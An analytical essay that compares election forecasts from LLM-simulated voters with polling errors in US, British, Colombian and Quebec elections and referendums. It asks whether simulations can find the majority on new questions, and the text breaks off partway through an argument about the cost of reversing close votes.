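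Calling seven states correctly is also weaker evidence when the same candidate won them all. Trump won all seven, so a model with a strong enough Republican lean would get every one right. In Georgia, with the same neutral background text, Harris led in the simulations of four of the six models that Zhou and colleagues tried, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Trump led with DeepSeek-V2.5 and with the version of Qwen-Max that supplied the main results. Although the models could not have learned who won, the score of six out of seven is better evidence about the choice of model than about simulated voters in general.

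### The Makerfield by-election

Reskilled's *Simulating the Makerfield by-election with LLMs* (2026) used newer models to forecast a British by-election held in 2026. It was published after the polls closed but before the result was known. Andy Burnham, the mayor of Greater Manchester, stood for Labour, and his main opponent was Robert Kenyon of Reform UK. Four models each simulated 42,265 voters, the number who would vote at a turnout of 55 percent.

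The profiles gave age, gender, ethnicity and a rough measure of household deprivation, matched to the constituency. Each simulated voter also received a list of the 14 candidates in random order and a page of background on the election, the national polls and recent local results.

Burnham won the real election by about 9,000 votes, a margin of roughly 21 points if turnout was near the assumed 55 percent. Burnham also won the simulation run with GPT-5.4 mini, but Kenyon won those run with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In the Grok and Gemini simulations, Burnham came third, behind the Green candidate. Three of the four models therefore produced the wrong winner, even though the real race was not close. The number of simulated voters did not cause these errors, because with 42,265 of them the random error in a vote share is only about a quarter of a point.

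GPT-5.4 mini also came close to the true gap between the two candidates. But before the count, the only reason to prefer it was that its result was nearest to the polls, and anyone who trusted the polls did not need the simulation. That afternoon, Polymarket also gave Burnham a 94 percent chance of winning, and the forecasting site Metaculus had closed with Labour at 88 percent.

The profiles didn't include how people had voted before, and the page of background mostly covered national polls and local elections in which Reform had done well. The models may have given these more weight than Burnham's personal popularity. They also took little account of Restore Britain, a party founded in February 2026 that came third. Reskilled describes the simulation as an afternoon's work with cheap models and draws no conclusion about whether stronger ones would do better.

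### Fourteen Senate races in 2026

Verasight's simulation of the 2026 Senate elections used a much stronger model and far more information about the voters. Its researchers drew 1,000 profiles for each of 14 competitive races from a table that divides the population into 21 million types of people. They had adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and the Pew Research Center's 2026 figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol estimated the probability that each person would vote for each candidate. The researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before election day and later compared them with polling averages from the same day.

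| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct winners, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |
| Root-mean-square error in the two-party margin (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean in the margin (points) | 5.7 towards Republicans | 3.8 towards Republicans |
| Error left after subtracting the average lean (points) | 6.0 | 5.1 |

The last row is calculated from the two above it, since the squared error equals the squared average lean plus the squared remainder. The shared lean makes up almost half of the simulation's squared error and about a third of the polls'. Even with a perfect correction for the lean, the simulation would have been slightly less accurate than polls corrected in the same way.

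The difference of one correct winner means very little. The difference in the size of the errors is more informative, but a national swing affects all 14 races held on one day, so they are far from independent tests. In another year the simulation might do better than the polls. Both also predicted the results five weeks ahead, so some of their error may come from voters who changed their minds.

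Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, built the simulation itself, and a company that sells such simulations might have built a better one. However, Verasight used a current model and a publicly documented method, and the forecasts could not use the election result. The comparison uses preliminary returns as of 5 November, two days after the election. Late counts can change the winner of a close race, but they are unlikely to remove an average error of 5.7 points.

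The direction of the error is perhaps the most surprising finding. Simulations of the 2024 election had mostly leaned towards the Democrats, some by 20 points of vote share, but this one leaned towards the Republicans by 5.7 points of margin, or almost three points of share. Subtracting the usual Democratic lean in advance would have made the forecasts worse.

Verasight's researchers found the largest errors among young voters, independents who lean towards neither party, and people who did not vote in 2024. The profiles of all three groups contain no firm party loyalty. If such people cast 30 percent of the votes and the simulation was right about everyone else, it would have to overstate the Republican share among them by 9.5 points to produce the total error. The profiles matched the results of 2024, when Republicans did well, so the model may have had too little information about how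 uncommitted voters had moved since then. This is a guess, but it would explain why the lean changed direction.

The simulated voters also differed too little from group to group, although the pattern of differences was broadly right, with a correlation of 0.79 between the simulated figures and those of the CNN Voter Poll. The reduced variation alone can hardly account for the Republican lean. If the simulation had moved every group's share 40 percent of the way toward a central value, that value would have to be about seven points more Republican than the actual vote to produce that lean.

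Two thirds of the lean also appeared in the polls. Either voters moved towards the Democrats in the last five weeks, or the polls and the simulation shared an error, which is possible if the model's information about the electorate came partly from published polls. The simulation leaned 1.9 points of margin further than the polls, or about one point of share. This is small compared with the lean in earlier simulations, but about as large as the bias that reverses a 51 to 49 vote.

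A reader who does not know which way a simulation leans can use its root-mean-square error to judge roughly how far to trust a lead. If future errors are like those of 2026 and roughly normally distributed, a candidate with 52 percent of the simulated two-party vote has about a 32 percent chance of losing the actual vote. For the same lead in the polling averages, the chance is about 27 percent. At 55 percent, the chance is 11 percent for the simulation and 6 percent for the polling averages.

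Once the average lean and remaining error of 2026 are taken into account, a Republican with 52 percent in the simulation had a 61 percent chance of losing, while a Democrat with the same share had about a 5 percent chance. Nobody could have known this five weeks before the election, when the record of earlier simulations suggested a lean in the opposite direction.

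## Polling misses in close elections

Polls of real people have a much longer record than simulated votes. That record covers hundreds of elections, many with several polls each, so researchers can measure how much error is common to all polls of an election and how much varies from poll to poll.

### Separating shared bias from scatter

Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level American elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. All the polls came from the last three weeks of the campaign, and their root-mean-square error was 3.5 percentage points of vote share.

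That is about twice what the pollsters' margins of error imply. For a poll of 800 people, the usual margin of error is 3.5 points either way, a range that should contain the true share 95 percent of the time. This corresponds to a typical error of about 1.8 points. The calculation accounts only for chance in who is sampled.

To separate shared bias from random error, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues modelled each poll result as the true share plus bias and scatter. In the model, all polls of one election have the same bias, apart from a steady drift as election day approaches. The scatter is at least as large as in a random sample of the same size, and can be larger because polling firms use different methods. If ten polls of a race cluster around 53 percent and the candidate gets 50, the model attributes most of the three points to bias and the spread within the cluster to scatter. When the researchers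 tested the model on artificial polls with no bias, it estimated a bias of only about 0.2 points.

| | Senate | Governor | President, by state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error of a poll (points of share) | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Error expected from random sampling alone | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Average size of the shared bias | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| How often the 95 percent range contained the result | 73% | 74% | 88% |

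The polls were biased towards Republicans in some elections and Democrats in others. These errors averaged out to near zero over the whole period, but that average is little help in predicting the bias in the next race.

Averaging polls helps little in a close race. If the bias in Senate races follows a normal distribution, its average size of 2.1 points means a standard deviation of about 2.6, and the bias makes up half of the squared error. Under that assumption, averaging 20 polls lowers the typical error from 3.7 points to 2.7, and no number of polls can lower it below 2.6, which is the typical error of a random sample of about 360 people.

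Suppose 20 Senate polls give A an average of 51 percent. If they were independent random samples of the usual size, A would have only about a 1 percent chance of losing. With the shared bias included, the chance is more than one in three. For a presidential race in one state, it is about one in four.

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest several reasons why polls err in the same direction. Pollsters have trouble reaching the same kinds of people, and they use similar rules to guess who will vote, so unexpected turnout affects all their polls. Supporters of the candidate who is behind may also be less willing to answer. The biases in a state's races for different offices were moderately correlated, at 0.39 to 0.50, as we would expect if polls missed the same voters in every race.

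Some of this apparent bias may be real change in opinion after the poll. Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, replaced the steady drift with a model in which opinion can rise or fall from day to day until it reaches the election result. They concluded that earlier estimates overstated the bias by about 10 percent for presidential elections and 25 percent for Senate elections. Even after that reduction, the average bias in a Senate race would be about 1.6 points, enough to reverse a 51 to 49 vote.

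Doubling the reported margin of error doesn't safely account for bias, because the margin shrinks as the sample grows but the bias does not. Andrew Gelman, one of Shirani-Mehr's co-authors, accepted this objection in the comments on *Survey Statistics*, a blog post about the study. In another comment, researchers who extended the model to 6,375 Senate polls from 1990 to 2022 report that errors have become smaller but more uniform. If so, individual polls have improved, but averaging them removes less of the remaining error.

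### Large misses with the right winner

*How Much Did Polls Underestimate Democrats?* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) is a provisional comparison of final polling averages with the results of 12 Senate races in 2026. The polls understated the Democrats' margin in all 12 races, by an average of 4.75 points, or about 2.4 points of vote share, but they favored the wrong candidate in only one, South Carolina.

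| Senate race, 2026 | Final polling average | Result | Miss in the margin (points) | Polled winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Democrat +9 | Democrat +18 | 9 | right |
| Texas | Democrat +3 | Democrat +12 | 9 | right |
| Iowa | Democrat +1 | Democrat +5 | 4 | right |
| South Carolina | Republican +1 | Democrat +4 | 5 | wrong |
| Florida | Republican +6 | Republican +3 | 3 | right |

In Georgia, the polls would have shown the Republican ahead only if they had understated the Democrat's margin by more than 18 points. In South Carolina, an error of more than four points in the same direction was enough. The South Carolina polls missed by little more than half as much as the Georgia polls but showed the wrong candidate ahead, so a forecaster judged only by the size of the error would have looked better in South Carolina.

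If the polls had understated the Democrats by nine points in all 12 races, as they did in Georgia and Texas, they would have shown the wrong candidate ahead in six. In Florida, the same error would only have made the Republican's lead look larger.

### The presidential elections of 2016 and 2020

Tierney and Volfovsky estimate that state polls overstated the Democratic vote share by about two points in both the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The polls indicated the wrong winner only in 2016. By most other measures, the 2020 error was larger.

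Polls underestimated Donald Trump in both 2016 and 2020. In 2016, he won the decisive states by less than a point each, so the bias was enough to show him behind in them. In 2020, Joe Biden won the closest states, including Wisconsin by 0.6 points, so the same bias only exaggerated his lead there. Polling averages also wrongly put Biden ahead in Florida, which Trump won by more than three points, but Biden did not need Florida to win the election.

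Shirani-Mehr and colleagues cite the 2016 election as an example of how errors shared between states can mislead forecasters. The day before the election, the *New York Times* put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 85 percent.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, held an inquiry after each election. For 2016, it found that many voters in the decisive states decided late and favoured Trump. It also found that many state polls included too many college graduates, who leaned towards Clinton, and were not weighted to correct for this.

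Pollsters then tried to fix the second problem by reaching more white voters without a degree in 2020, but they underestimated Trump by even more, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Americké průzkumy se opět spletly, tentokrát podcenily demokraty*. In its second inquiry, AAPOR found that the error in national polls was the largest in 40 years. Neither late deciders nor a failure to weight by education explained it this time. AAPOR could not establish the cause, but suspected that the Republicans who answered polls differed politically from those who did not.

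This is a form of nonresponse bias, which arises when people who do not answer would vote differently from those who do. It is hard to detect because the sample can look balanced. Suppose Republicans make up 48 percent of the electorate and 94 percent of them support their candidate, but only 90 percent of the Republicans who answer polls do. A pollster who weights Republicans to 48 percent of the sample still understates the candidate's support by 1.9 points, about the size of the miss in 2020.

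### The British general election of 2015

The final polls before the 2015 British election showed the Conservatives and Labour almost level, and commentators expected no party to win a majority. The Conservatives won by about 6.5 points and took a majority of the seats. In a two-party comparison, the polls had understated the Conservative share by more than three points.

The polling industry set up an independent inquiry, which concluded that unrepresentative samples were the main cause. The pollsters had reached too many Labour supporters and too few Conservatives, and their weighting did little to correct this. A late swing could account for at most about one point of the margin the polls missed, so polls taken on election day would still have been badly wrong.

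The final polls were also more alike than random sampling would produce. The inquiry could not rule out that some pollsters had adjusted their methods in ways that brought their figures closer to those of other firms. Whatever the reason, the agreement made a tie look well established even though the polls shared the same error.

### From 2024 to 2026, the direction reversed

For the 2024 presidential election, pollsters made sure that their samples contained enough people who had voted for Trump in 2020, but they underestimated him again. The polls missed by an average of about three points in both 2016 and 2024, according to Marc Novicoff of *The Atlantic*, quoted in Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026).

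In 2024 an error of this size was enough to reverse the predicted winner. *Post-2024 U.S. Presidential Election Analysis of Election and Poll Data* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) took a simple average of the late polls in each of 44 states. The averages had the right winner in 41 but wrongly put Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. With the seven contests that lacked usable polls added, all of them safe, Harris would have had exactly the 270 electoral votes she needed. Trump won by 312 to 226.

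Zheng and colleagues then corrected the averages for the bias they had measured in 2016 and 2020, and got all 44 states right. They did this after the election, but with a method published before it. The correction varied by state, but on average it moved a little over two points of vote share from the Democrat to the Republican in an even race, or about 4.4 points of margin.

In 2026, the same correction would have made the polling averages much less accurate, because the polls understated support for the Democrats. In the final Senate averages that Talking Points Memo collected, Democrats led by 1 to 4 points in Iowa, Ohio, Texas, Kansas and Maine. Shifting those averages 4.4 points toward the Republicans would have put them ahead in all five states, and Democrats won all five. Zheng and colleagues did not propose using the correction this way. They trained it on presidential elections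 with Trump on the ballot, and they attribute its success partly to his being the candidate each time. Still, the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024 had all supported a correction that would have failed at the next national election.

Pew Research Center (2026) compared the polls with the results of 27 races for senator and governor. The polls understated the Democratic margin by about four points on average, and by at least two points in 21 of the races. They overstated it only in the race for governor of Pennsylvania, which the Democrat won by about 22 points.

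The errors varied widely between states but were often similar for two races in the same state. In Texas, the polls missed by 8.9 points for both senator and governor, and in Georgia by 8.9 and 8.2. In Kansas, they missed by less than a point for both. Across the ten states where Pew lists both races, the correlation between the two errors is about 0.66, though Texas and Georgia account for much of it. Polling a second race in the same state therefore does little to confirm that the polls there are accurate.

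Analysts disagree about how badly the polls missed in 2026. Polls of the national House vote had Democrats ahead by about 9 points, and they won by about 14. In *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong* (2026), the British polling analyst Peter Kellner calls this the largest national error in any presidential or midterm election this century. The pollster Lakshya Jain, quoted in Political Wire's *The Polls Missed the Blue Tsunami* (2026), also considers the miss worse than in 2016 and close to that of 2020. G. Elliott Morris, who wrote the earlier Verasight report on simulated respondents, judges it less severe in his newsletter, Strength In Numbers (2026). He averages the errors across individual races instead of looking only at the national vote. On that measure, Democrats beat their polls by 3.5 points, against a typical miss of 2.8 since 1998, and the year ranks behind 2020,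 1998 and 2016. By his count, it was also the first time since 2012 that the polls had underestimated Democrats overall.

### Did the polls misjudge turnout or miss the right people?

Morris argues that turnout models explain most of the 2026 miss. A turnout model is a pollster's method for deciding which respondents will vote and how much each should count. He thinks pollsters reached a politically representative group of people but gave too little weight to those who went on to vote.

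His main evidence comes from his own polls with Verasight. He weighted all adults so that their recalled votes matched the 2024 result, a 1.5-point lead for Trump. But among respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026, Harris voters outnumbered Trump voters by 5.2 points. The gap was about 5 points in a survey of people who actually voted. The definite voters preferred Democrats for the House by 15.2 points, close to the actual margin of about 14.

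Morris had not published that figure as his forecast. His final estimate weighted people by how likely they said they were to vote, and it had Democrats ahead by 12. In that estimate, 86 percent of Harris voters and 81 percent of Trump voters turned out, a ratio of 1.06. To match the actual electorate, the ratio had to be about 1.14. Morris calculates that this difference lowered the Democrats' margin in his estimate by about 3.5 points. Since his poll understated their margin by only two points, another error must have favoured them.

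Other pollsters relied more on whether people had voted before, which usually improves a poll because people exaggerate how likely they are to vote. In 2026, however, respondents who had skipped the 2024 election but said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by about 50 points. A model that discounted people without a voting record removed some of the strongest Democratic support.

In the last three weeks, 32 public polls gave results for both registered and likely voters. In 25 of them, the likely-voter figure was more Republican. The likely-voter figures missed by 4.4 points on average, and the registered-voter figures missed by 2.6. The turnout models made these polls worse, but removing them would have left more than half of the error. Some of that remaining error could be due to turnout too, because registered voters include many people who stayed home, and more of them seem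 to have been Republicans.

Morris acknowledges that his first test would not detect a shortage of Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats, because it compares people only by how they voted in 2024. He therefore also checked the rate of switching. In his final poll, 9 percent of Trump voters who were certain to vote chose a Democrat, compared with 7 percent in the survey of actual voters, so switchers do not seem to have been missing. These figures are national, however, and FOX 13's *Polling after the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that polls in several states, including Georgia and Texas, underestimated how many Trump voters had switched. Those two states had some of the largest misses.

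Kellner blames the error on how the polls measured particular groups. Democrats led by 41 points among voters under 30, but the polls that published figures for this group put the lead at around 20. He attributes about half of the five-point national error to this gap. If under-30s cast 12 percent of the votes, a 21-point gap would add about 2.5 points to the national error, which matches his estimate. The polls also understated the Democratic lead by about 15 points among Black voters and 10 among Asian voters, which he says accounts for another two points. But young Black and Asian voters are counted in both calculations, so the two estimates may overlap.

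Turnout could also explain some of what Kellner observed. If a pollster leaves out young people who have never voted before, and those people are mostly Democrats, the poll will understate the Democratic lead among young voters even if every respondent answers accurately. Doug Rivers, YouGov's chief scientist, said the firm had the amount of switching about right but underestimated turnout among younger and minority voters. AtlasIntel, however, got close to the true figure for under-30s by recruiting respondents differently, which suggests that some of the other firms' samples were at fault. The two explanations seem to partly describe the same missing voters, and I would not assign a percentage to either. About a week after the election, Pew thought it was much too early to identify the causes because records of who voted were not yet available.

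Memories of earlier misses probably contributed too. Democrats are more willing to answer surveys, so pollsters tend to make their results a little more conservative, the Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg said in KJZZ's *How well did polls predict the blue wave?* (2026). According to ČT24, the *New York Times* and Siena College gave some respondents more weight if the car they drove suggested Republican leanings. But overcorrection cannot be the whole explanation. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson 2026) ranked five pollsters on the six Senate races that forecasters considered toss-ups, and the *Times* and Siena came first, with an average miss of 2.1 points of margin. Emerson came last with 7.15, though it had polled only four of the six.

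### What polls and simulated votes have in common

A turnout model can affect a poll much as a language model affects a simulated vote. The pollster applies one set of rules to every respondent, so a mistake in the rules biases the whole poll. Pollsters who relied on voting records expected the 2026 electorate to resemble earlier ones, and a language model likewise learns how groups vote from text about earlier elections.

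Unlike a simulation, a poll contains new answers from real people. The 2026 polls understated the national margin by five points, but they still captured most of the movement since 2024, when Trump won the popular vote. A simulated voter can reflect such a change only if the model has learned about it or the researcher describes it in the prompt. Verasight's simulated Senate races, which used profiles matched to the 2024 result, leaned further towards the Republicans than polls from the same day.

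Human answers can also help pollsters find a mistake after the election. Morris could recount only the respondents who were certain to vote and come within about a point of the result. He knew by then which group to choose, so this does not show that he could have made the better forecast in October, but his data did contain the information. Reweighting simulated voters would not help in the same way, because it does not correct the model's errors within each group.

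Polling firms also differ more from one another than repeated runs of one model do, because they recruit people differently and use different turnout models. In 2026, AtlasIntel's figures for young voters were at least some warning that the other polls might be wrong.

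## Polling misses in close referendums

A referendum usually has two options and no districts, so polls show the wrong side ahead whenever they understate the winning side's share by more than half the true margin. The table compares final polls with official results, leaving out undecided voters.

| Referendum and option | Share in final polls (%) | Share in the result (%) | Error (points) | Half the true margin (points) | Polled winner |
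|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, EU membership, 2016: Remain | 52.3 | 48.1 | +4.2 | 1.9 | wrong |
| Colombia, peace agreement, 2016: Yes | 64.0 | 49.8 | +14.2 | 0.2 | wrong |
| Quebec, sovereignty, 1995: Yes | 52.9 | 49.4 | +3.5 | 0.6 | wrong |
| Denmark, Maastricht Treaty, 1992: Yes | 52.4 | 49.3 | +3.1 | 0.7 | wrong |
| Ireland, divorce, 1995: Yes | 53.2 | 50.3 | +2.9 | 0.3 | right |
| Scotland, independence, 2014: No | 53 | 55 | −2 | 5 | right |

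*Do people tend to vote against change in referendums* (Fisher and Renwick, 2016) gives the Danish and Irish figures, and *Pollsters consistently under-estimate the ‘status quo’ vote in their final referendum polls* (Pack) gives the Scottish ones. The Danish and Irish polls were wrong by almost the same amount in the same direction. The error only exaggerated the winner's lead in Ireland, but it put the losing side ahead in Denmark. In Scotland, the polls would have had to understate No by more than five points to show Yes winning.

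### The UK's vote to leave the European Union

The British Polling Council, the pollsters' industry body, lists seven final polls for the June 2016 referendum. Six of them had Remain ahead, and all seven overstated its share. Three were within the usual three-point margin of error, so each looks acceptable on its own. But if errors were equally likely in either direction, all seven polls would err the same way in only about one in 64 referendums.

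Populus interviewed 4,740 people, more than any other firm on the list, yet had the largest miss, at seven points. The typical error from random sampling in a poll of that size is 0.7 points.

For much of the EU referendum campaign, telephone polls had Remain ahead by 55 to 45 while internet polls had the two sides level, according to The Conversation's *EU referendum how the polls got it wrong again*. After the vote, Clarke, Goodwin and Whiteley (2016), in *Leave was always in the lead*, analysed 121 polls and found that the internet polls had done substantially better. After allowing for differences in method, they concluded that Leave was almost certainly ahead throughout the last month.

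Many pollsters also changed how they handled turnout and undecided voters for their final estimates. The final polls of eight companies put Remain ahead by 52 to 48 on average. If the companies had kept their earlier methods, the average would have been 50 to 50, which is closer to the result but still doesn't identify the winner. The Conversation therefore attributes at least half of the error to these late changes.

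John Curtice, then president of the British Polling Council, pointed out that the polls had correctly shown a close race that either side could win. Gahner's *Brexit was not a polling failure* also disputes the view that the polls failed. A four-point error is not extraordinary for an estimate of public opinion, and the polls had missed the general election a year earlier by more than three points. But four points was more than twice the error needed to reverse the winner.

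### Colombia's peace agreement

In October 2016, Colombians voted on a peace agreement between the government and the FARC guerrillas. The last two polls gave Yes 62 and 66 percent, but No won by 55,651 votes out of 12.8 million. The agreement would have passed if about 28,000 No voters, or 0.22 percent of the total, had voted Yes instead. The two polls overestimated the Yes share by an average of 14 percentage points, about 65 times as much.

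Basset (2018), in *Claves del rechazo del plebiscito para la paz en Colombia*, gives two main reasons why polls missed the result of Colombia's peace plebiscite. Most polls sampled only the largest cities and at best a few medium-sized ones, so they overrepresented urban and wealthier people. Pollsters also failed to anticipate that Yes supporters would be less likely to vote. Only 37 percent of registered voters took part.

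Turnout alone could have reversed the result, but only if the gap in turnout between the two sides was very large. If the electorate preferred Yes by 64 to 36, about 29 percent of Yes supporters and 52 percent of No supporters would have had to vote. A comparison with the 2014 presidential run-off suggests a smaller gap. President Juan Manuel Santos had won that election largely on a promise of peace, against a candidate whose party later campaigned for No. Yes received about 1.5 million fewer votes than Santos had (roughly a fifth), while No received about half a million fewer than his opponent (7 percent). Unless many people changed sides between the two votes, most of the polling error probably came from the samples.

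Turnout fell especially sharply on the Caribbean coast. Basset writes that local political bosses had mobilised voters there for Santos in 2014 but had less to gain from a referendum, which affected their own power less directly. A voter's age, sex and education would not reveal this, and a simulation would miss it if simulated voters were asked only how they would vote.

Many countries require a minimum turnout, or support from a minimum share of all eligible voters, as well as a majority. Fisher and Renwick counted 268 national referendums in democracies since 1990, excluding Switzerland. The side proposing change won a majority in 186, but these requirements meant that only 106 passed. In Italy in 1999, 91.5 percent voted for a proposal that failed because turnout was 49.6 percent, just below the required 50. A simulation could therefore predict the vote share perfectly and still get the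 outcome wrong. Under such rules, opponents may also do better to stay at home than to vote No.

### Quebec's undecided voters

In Quebec's sovereignty referendum on 30 October 1995, No won by 54,288 votes on a turnout of 93.5 percent, according to Élections Québec's *1995 referendum on Québec's accession to sovereignty*. Cloutier's *The Quebec Referendum* collects all 23 polls published during the campaign. In the polls from the last of the campaign's four phases, Yes led by 46 to 41 percent on average, with 13 percent undecided, unwilling to answer or planning not to vote.

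Whether these polls had the wrong winner depends on what happened to that 13 percent. Without them, Yes leads with 52.9 percent. Many observers instead gave three quarters of them to No, which seemed to fit recent Quebec votes. Yes then has

46 + 13 × 0.25 = 49.25 percent

which is almost exactly its official share. Yes would have stayed ahead if it had received more than 4 of the 13 points.

Cloutier doubts this explanation. He argues that people who decide at the last minute tend to follow the campaign's momentum, which favoured Yes until polling stopped on 26 October. He suggests instead that Prime Minister Jean Chrétien's televised address and a huge rally of people from across Canada may have won voters for No in the final days. With no polls from the last four days, it is hard to choose between the two explanations. A simulation could easily hide the problem of undecided voters, because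 simulated respondents seldom say that they are unsure.

### Do referendum polls miss by more?

A large study of national polls by Jennings and Wlezien covers 351 general elections in 45 countries but no referendums. The best evidence on referendums comes from Fisher and Renwick, who compared polling averages with the results of 99 national referendums since 1990. Each average used up to six of the last polls, all from the final ten days. The average was off by more than ten points in 19 cases, and in some by more than 20 or even 40. If averages of American Senate polls have a typical error of about 2.7 points and the errors are normally distributed, a ten-point miss should happen in fewer than one in a thousand Senate races.

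Some of those referendums attracted little attention or had poor polls, so prominent and close votes make a fairer comparison. Fisher and Renwick list 34 referendums in which the polls gave the side proposing change between 40 and 60 percent. Their figures give a root-mean-square error of 3.7 points of vote share for the polling averages, about a third larger than for the Senate averages. The list seems to leave out misses of more than ten points, which would make referendum polls look more accurate than they are. But many of these countries have fewer polls than an American Senate race, which may explain part of the difference.

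The polls had the wrong side ahead in five of the 34 referendums, including four of the seven that ended between 49 and 51 percent.

Whether polls picked the wrong winner can depend on which polls are counted. In Greece's July 2015 referendum on its creditors' bailout terms, Yes received 38.7 percent. Fisher and Renwick's average of the final polls gave Yes 48 percent, which correctly had No winning. Number Cruncher Politics' *Why are the polls getting it wrong in so many countries?* uses only polls that finished in the last 48 hours before the vote, which had Yes ahead by 0.3 points. By that count, the polls had the wrong winner and missed the margin by 22.9 points, more than the combined errors of the three worst British general elections for pollsters.

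Polls in a referendum can all miss in the same direction. Fisher and Renwick (2016) looked at the ten British referendums with more than one poll in the last month of the campaign. In five of them, the result fell outside the range of that month's polls. All the polls overstated support for change in four of these, and all understated it in the fifth, the vote on tax-raising powers for the Scottish Parliament.

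### The drift towards the status quo

A common explanation for these errors is that undecided voters choose the status quo. Across the 99 referendums, the status quo did 3.3 points better on average than in the final polls. Without the 19 extreme misses, the gap was 1.5 points, and among the remaining referendums, it was 1.7 points in the 20 with polls between 45 and 55 percent. In the ten British referendums, polls from the final week overstated support for change by an average of 2.25 points.

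Correcting polls for this drift makes them worse at picking winners. Subtracting 1.7 points from the polled share for change in each of the 34 referendums reduces the typical error from 3.7 to 3.4 points, but it fixes none of the five wrong winners and adds a sixth, in Slovenia's 2010 vote on its border with Croatia. Subtracting the full 3.3 points fixes three wrong winners but creates six new ones, raising the total from five to eight. Most polls in these referendums overstated support for change, but two of the five wrong winners came from polls that understated it. In Costa Rica in 2007, for example, a free-trade agreement polled at 44 percent and won almost 52.

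The drift also depends on which option counts as the status quo. Fisher and Renwick treated accepting the Greek bailout terms as the change. A reader objected that rejecting them nearly amounted to leaving the euro, which would have been the greater change. Reversing the coding for this one referendum lowers the average drift in the 20 close cases from 1.7 points to 0.8.

Before the UK's vote, the drift seemed to favour Remain. Kellner (2016), in *Don’t celebrate too soon, Brexiters*, cited six earlier British contests that had moved late towards the status quo. Fisher and Shorrocks (2016), in *Final combined EU Referendum forecast*, gave Remain a 66.5 percent chance of winning, and the part of their forecast based on past referendums and polls gave it 64 percent. Both probabilities left a substantial chance of a Leave victory. But adding the average British drift to the final polls would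 have put Remain at about 54.6 percent of the vote, an error of more than six points, compared with four for the polls alone.

The drift may still have been real. In a later analysis of survey data, Fisher found that people who were uncertain where Brexit would lead were more likely to vote Remain. Number Cruncher Politics' *Referendum reflection* notes that Remain gained a point or two in both polls published on the day of the vote. If the drift was real, the polls probably showed the correct direction of movement but misstated the initial level of support, an error that a correction for late movement cannot fix.

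### From partisan elections to new questions

Pollsters have years of experience with general elections, but each referendum may ask something new. According to The Conversation's article, British elections are mainly about left and right, with class as the main social divide, while the EU referendum divided people more by education and age. Some British pollsters did not routinely ask about education. Suppose graduates make up 30 percent of voters but 40 percent of a sample, and that 70 percent of graduates and 40 percent of other voters choose Remain. Remain's true share is 49 percent, but the poll shows 52 percent. In a general election where graduates and other voters vote alike, the same sample would cause no error.

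Weighting a sample by past votes doesn't help either if nobody has voted on the question before. Gahner adds that uneven turnout, nonresponse and late changes of mind are a particular problem in referendums because most are held only once, though he has not systematically compared referendums with elections.

A simulated vote on a new policy or value question has the same disadvantages. Simulations of partisan elections depend heavily on party loyalty, which is why GPT-3 did so much better with strong partisans than with independents. Parties have no established position on whether a chatbot should refuse a racist joke, so a voter's party may be a poor predictor of their answer. The researcher also lacks an earlier result to use in setting the mix of profiles, which Verasight had for its Senate forecasts.

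Results from GPT-6 Sol fit this pattern. Its typical error in Verasight's Senate races was about four points of vote share, but it missed by at least 11 points on each of the eight policy questions that Jang and colleagues put to simulated Koreans. The Senate error would therefore have been a poor predictor of the error on any of the Korean questions. The type of question may not explain the whole gap, because the studies also differ in country, profiles and question format.

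Success at predicting partisan elections is therefore weak evidence that a simulation can find the majority on a new question. It shows that the model has learned how groups of voters relate to parties and candidates, but not that it can predict how those groups would divide on a question where party loyalty is little help.

### When a referendum follows party lines

A referendum can behave much like an election if politicians take clear sides. *Votando por la paz* (Álvarez Vanegas and Garzón Vergara, 2016) says Colombia's 2016 referendum did, and calls it a poor copy of the 2014 run-off. Basset found a correlation of 0.81 between the local vote shares for Santos in 2014 and for Yes in 2016. A model that has learned how people vote in elections has useful information about referendums like this.

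In Colombia, that information would have given a better forecast than the polls. Santos won 53.1 percent of the votes cast for the two candidates in 2014, so reusing that figure would have overstated Yes by 3.3 points, compared with 14.2 for the polls. The forecast would still have been wrong about the winner, because Yes fell only 0.2 points short of half the vote. A high correlation does not prevent this error. If support for Yes had been exactly three points below Santos's share in every municipality, the correlation would have been perfect, but the forecast would still have overstated Yes by three points.

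Party cues also predicted how people voted better than whether they voted. When Basset calculated the shares from all registered voters instead of valid votes, the correlation fell to 0.62, largely because many of Santos's supporters on the Caribbean coast stayed home.

A prominent leader's position can also be a misleading guide to the result. Fisher and Renwick's preliminary count found 21 referendums in which the prime minister opposed the proposed change, and the change passed only once, when Malta legalised divorce in 2011. The day before the UK voted, they wrote that this did not bode well for Leave. Leave won even though the prime minister, David Cameron, opposed leaving the EU.

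A simulation's accuracy in predicting elections carries over better to new questions when people's answers closely follow party lines. Abortion divides the parties in the United States, so a profile that includes party affiliation gives the model a good deal of information about the likely answer. But people may divide quite differently on how neutrally a chatbot should discuss abortion.

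## What a wrong close call costs, and whether other voting rules avoid it

A bias of a few points reverses only close votes, and reversing a close vote arguably does little harm. If 51 percent of voters want A and 49 percent want B, a simulation that wrongly picks B disappoints 51 percent of voters instead of 49 percent.

The argument runs as follows:

1. An outcome is better the more voters prefer it, and every voter's preference counts the same.
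2. A bias of b points can reverse a vote only if the true winner has less than 50 + b percent.
3. A reversal therefore disappoints at most 2b percent more voters, which is little if b is small.

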